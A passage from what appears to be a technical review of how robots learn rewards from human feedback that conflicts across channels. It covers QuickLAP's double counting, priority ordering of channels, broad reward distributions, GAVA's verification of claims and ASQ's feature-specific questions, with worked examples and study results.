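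Error-free models have an extreme version of the same problem. Larian and colleagues note that as β approaches infinity, every piece of feedback becomes a strict constraint on the weights. Choosing (0,1) over (1,0) then requires w₂ to be at least as large as w₁. If the person later makes the opposite choice, w₁ must also be at least as large as w₂, which leaves only the line w₁ = w₂. Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of the remaining region, which is zero for a line, so a person who contradicted themselves would appear to have removed all ambiguity. Their analysis assumes that people don't make such mistakes, but a robot in a home can't rely on that assumption.

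### Counting a push twice

Multiplying the evidence from two channels also gives the wrong answer when one channel has influenced how the learner reads the other. Suppose the person picks the path near them and mumbles, "That one's better." The remark adds no evidence beyond the choice. But a language model that has seen the choice may score the remark as favouring B by a factor of 2.72, just as the choice does. Multiplying the two gives odds of 7.4 to 1 and a belief in B of 0.88, instead of the 0.73 that the choice alone supports.

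QuickLAP is open to this error because GPT-4o's prompt includes the feature changes caused by the push. Suppose the push raises the cone feature by 0.4 and the person's remark is vague, so GPT-4o outputs the same 0.4. With Λ = 1, the formula still changes the weight by 0.4, but the variance falls as if there were a second source of evidence. If GPT-4o instead outputs 2.0, the maximum under the cap, and the language variance is 1, the weight rises by 1.2, which is three times the push's normal effect, even though the person has given no new information.

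The prompt also lists the weights after a physical update. These already include the push, so GPT-4o could reasonably propose only the further change that seems necessary. But the formula treats its answer as an estimate of the whole change from the old weights. The result could therefore be too small as well as too large, depending on how GPT-4o interprets the prompt.

Hiding the push isn't a good solution, since QuickLAP's error rose considerably when GPT-4o had no physical context. Probability theory allows the learner to use the push as context:

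P(push, words | w) = P(push | w) · P(words | push, w)

The last term is the probability that someone who wants w, and has just made this push, would say these words. A vague remark is about equally probable under every weighting, so it adds almost nothing. QuickLAP instead uses GPT-4o to estimate how the weights should change given both the push and the words, which is a problem because that estimate already includes the push.

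Double counting also makes contradictions harder to notice. If someone says "stay away" while moving towards an obstacle, a language model that sees the movement may interpret the words to fit it, for example as referring to a different obstacle. The formula then receives two signals that agree, even though the person's words and movement conflicted.

### Letting one channel always win

A designer can avoid estimating each channel's reliability by fixing an order of priority. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) warns that a programmed reward, a teacher's praise and a teacher's instructions can contradict one another. Some of the earlier systems it describes simply carried out the instructions. One took a weighted average of the instructed action and the action it would have chosen itself. Another used a measure of confidence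 to choose between its own policy and a model built from the instructions.

A fixed priority is predictable, so people can learn to work with it. If they know that the robot always puts language above demonstrations, they can correct a bad demonstration by describing the mistake. But any fixed order is wrong for some of the five causes of conflict. If language always takes priority, the robot can recover from a slip of the hand in a demonstration, but it will follow the wrong instruction when the word "not" gets dropped. If the latest feedback always takes priority, the robot will adapt when a person changes their mind, but it will also follow the latest feedback when that feedback is a mistake.

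Some learners implicitly rank one feedback channel above another. In ELEMENTAL, a slow demonstration can override a written request for speed, whereas in PROF, the demonstration can only select among programs that a language model wrote after reading the request.

Giving one feedback channel priority over another is easier to justify for immediate control than for learning. If a driver says "right" but then turns the wheel left, the car should go left. Its learning system can still collect more evidence before changing how the car drives in the future.

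### Keeping both hypotheses open

A robot can sometimes act on conflicting feedback without deciding which channel is right. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies the case where two sources lead to conflicting reward functions. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the robot has the right model of how each source works, and a conflict is a sign that at least one model is wrong. The paper proposes using a broader distribution over reward functions instead, and choosing the behaviour with the highest expected reward under that distribution.

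In the mug example, suppose a third path keeps a moderate distance from the laptop and passes fairly close to the person, with features (0.6, 0.6). It earns 0.6 under either hypothesis. If the belief in A is 0.77, the path that avoids the laptop has an expected reward of 0.77, so the robot takes it and earns nothing if B is true. If the robot responds to the conflict by lowering its belief in A to 0.55, the third path becomes the better choice, but the robot then earns 0.6 instead of 1 if A is true.

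Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a trade-off between conservatism and informativeness. A very broad distribution over reward functions protects the robot against wrong models but discards much of what the person has communicated. They report that their Multitask Inverse Reward Design algorithm and a variant of it strike a good balance in a toy environment.

Keeping both hypotheses helps only when a reasonable compromise exists. If the desk is so narrow that every path either crosses the laptop or stays far from the person, a robot that maximises expected reward follows the more probable hypothesis. A broader distribution over A and B also doesn't include "avoid the laptop when the mug is full" if the robot has no feature for how full the mug is.

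### GAVA checks the facts first

Some contradictions concern facts, and a robot can settle those by looking. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, treat a correction as a claim that may be false. Their method, GAVA (Grounded Advice Verification and Arbitration), deals with claims about where a household object is. The agent can accept the claim, reject it, inspect the place or ask the speaker. It picks the response with the lowest expected loss. If π is the probability that the claim is true and a mistake in either direction costs C, the losses are:

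- accepting: (1 − π) · C
- rejecting: π · C
- inspecting: the cost of the inspection, provided it is certain to give the answer
- asking: the cost of the question + (1 − γ) · F + γ(1 − η) · C

F is the smaller of the losses from accepting and rejecting. The reply settles the matter with probability γ, and a reply that settles it is correct with probability η.

In one example, the agent has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the speaker claims the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. With π = 0.5 and C = 1, accepting and rejecting the claim each have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking a question has a loss of 0.25 and inspecting has a loss of 0.10, so the agent goes to the cabinet. The closed cabinet gives no evidence either way, so the agent opens it, finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

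Asking an unreliable speaker a question can be worse than guessing. In one of the paper's settings, each question carries a penalty of 1.75 and each mistake a penalty of 6. The speaker's reply settles the matter 70% of the time, and 90% of those replies are correct. When a guess has an even chance of being right, asking has an expected loss of 3.07, compared with 3.00 for guessing. An inspection that takes one or two actions, with a penalty of 1 each, is better than both.

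Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text-only simulator of household tasks, and paired every true claim with a false one about the same object. When GAVA inspected every claim, it resolved them all correctly, which was inevitable because the simulator lists everything in an opened cabinet. The more informative experiments measured how much checking GAVA could avoid.

For these, GAVA set π from how often objects had appeared in each place during training games. A mistake costs 6 and a short inspection costs 1, so GAVA skips the inspection when either possibility has a probability above 83%. In 308 scenarios, this lowered the average total cost by 0.58 compared with always inspecting, but led to four mistakes. A version that used the same counts but never inspected made 32 mistakes. GAVA had no clear advantage over a version that could ask the speaker but couldn't inspect anything.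 Its cost was 0.21 lower, with a confidence interval from 0.63 lower to 0.22 higher.

Even the methods that treated false claims as true completed every task, because the agent could keep searching after a wrong turn. A robot that spills coffee on a laptop can't recover so easily. The speakers were also simulated, and GAVA received each correction as a standard claim, so it didn't have to interpret sentences.

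The bigger limitation for reward learning is that a robot can't observe a person's preferences by inspecting the room. The mug robot could check whether the mug is empty, which might explain why the person chose the path that passes over the laptop, but it can't see whether they care about the laptop.

### Asking the person

The same calculation can help the robot decide when to ask about a preference. Suppose a mistake carries a loss of 6 and a question a loss of 1.75, as before, but the person is easier to understand, so that 95% of replies give a definite answer and 98% of those answers are correct. The losses for three of the beliefs from the start of the section are as follows.

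| Assumptions | Belief in A | Expected loss from acting | Expected loss from asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, sentence fully trusted | 0.77 | 1.39 | 1.93 | Act on A |
| β = 3, sentence fully trusted | 0.31 | 1.86 | 1.96 | Act on B |
| β = 1, sentence perhaps uninformative | 0.63 | 2.24 | 1.98 | Ask |

The first two robots draw opposite conclusions from the same feedback, and neither asks a question. Only the robot that allows for the possibility that the sentence is uninformative is uncertain enough to ask one. A rule for asking questions therefore can't make up for overconfidence in the feedback.

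The wording of the question matters too. Asking "Did you mean the path over the laptop?" could reveal a wrong click, but finding a missing feature calls for a more open question, such as "Why was it all right to pass over the laptop that time?"

*Robots That Know What to Ask* deals with a related problem, in which people fail to demonstrate something they care about. Its method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying or ASQ, gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

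P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + …)

If βᵢ is close to zero, the person paid little attention to feature i, and the demonstrations say almost nothing about its weight. The method works as follows:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the initial demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with simulations in which a robot either optimised the feature or ignored it. A language model limits the comparison to features that matter for the task.
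3. It works out which features the person most likely neglected and names them, for example: "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."
4. The person gives new demonstrations with those features in mind.
5. The robot fits the reward to all the demonstrations. For the named features, β is low in the initial demonstrations and high in the new ones. For the other features, it is the other way round.

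Using a separate β for each feature can resolve some apparent contradictions. Suppose the person says that the laptop matters but passes it at distances of 10, 40 and 25 centimetres in three demonstrations. With a single β, this variation suggests that the laptop hardly matters, which contradicts the remark. If β is near zero for the laptop feature alone, the demonstrations are no longer evidence against the remark.

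In the simulated tests, targeted questions beat random ones. The tests started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then added up to five new demonstrations.

In the user study, 12 participants guided a physical Franka arm by hand. Before each set of new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where the best trajectory scores 1 and the worst 0.

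| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), but the gain was small, and much of it came from the weighting in the last step. Without the weighting, the demonstrations from people who knew the feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, their differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature therefore helps mainly by giving the robot a good basis for assuming which feature the person was attending to.

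Participants didn't find the named feature any less work. Five preferred it, five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. One participant said it was easier to fix a path they could see. Naming the feature and showing the behaviour together might work better than either alone, but the study didn't test that.

In the user study, the robot always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show how well ASQ finds neglected features in real people's demonstrations. Participants also knew from the start that all four features mattered. In the mug conflict, the robot hasn't established whether the laptop matters at all. The researchers suggest that a future version could ask about this before requesting more demonstrations.

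ASQ would also miss a contradiction between a person's words and their behaviour if the behaviour was consistent. If the person passed 10 centimetres from the laptop every time, the robot would not ask about it, even if they had just told it to keep well away. To catch this, the robot would have to compare the demonstrations with the person's words as well as with one another.

### Contradictions in the experiments

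Researchers have barely tested reward learners on words and behaviour that deliberately contradict each other.

| Work | What could disagree | Where the disagreement came from |
|---|---|---|
| Abi Nader and colleagues | Words and steering | One participant's accidental mistake |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Demonstrations and comparisons | Simulated errors and the ordinary mistakes of seven people |
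| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Two learned reward functions | A toy environment |
| Cheng and colleagues | A spoken claim and the facts | False claims generated by a program |
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | Demonstrations and the person's full preference | Demonstrations that neglected a feature |

Only the first row involves both the words and the physical behaviour of the same person. GAVA's contradictions are the most systematic, but they concern object locations and involve no real people. The benchmark with Literal Lisa and Pragmatic Pia tests unreliable speakers, but not whether their behaviour contradicts what they say.

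In a direct test, experimenters could assign participants a preference to teach and then introduce faults with known causes. They could reverse some of the participants' choices, remove a "not" from a transcript, hide a feature from the robot, or change the assigned preference halfway through. They could then measure whether the robot learned the right reward, became less certain after a contradiction, and identified the cause. The gap between what people say they want and how they act would be the hardest cause to study this way, because participants would be teaching an assigned preference instead of their own.
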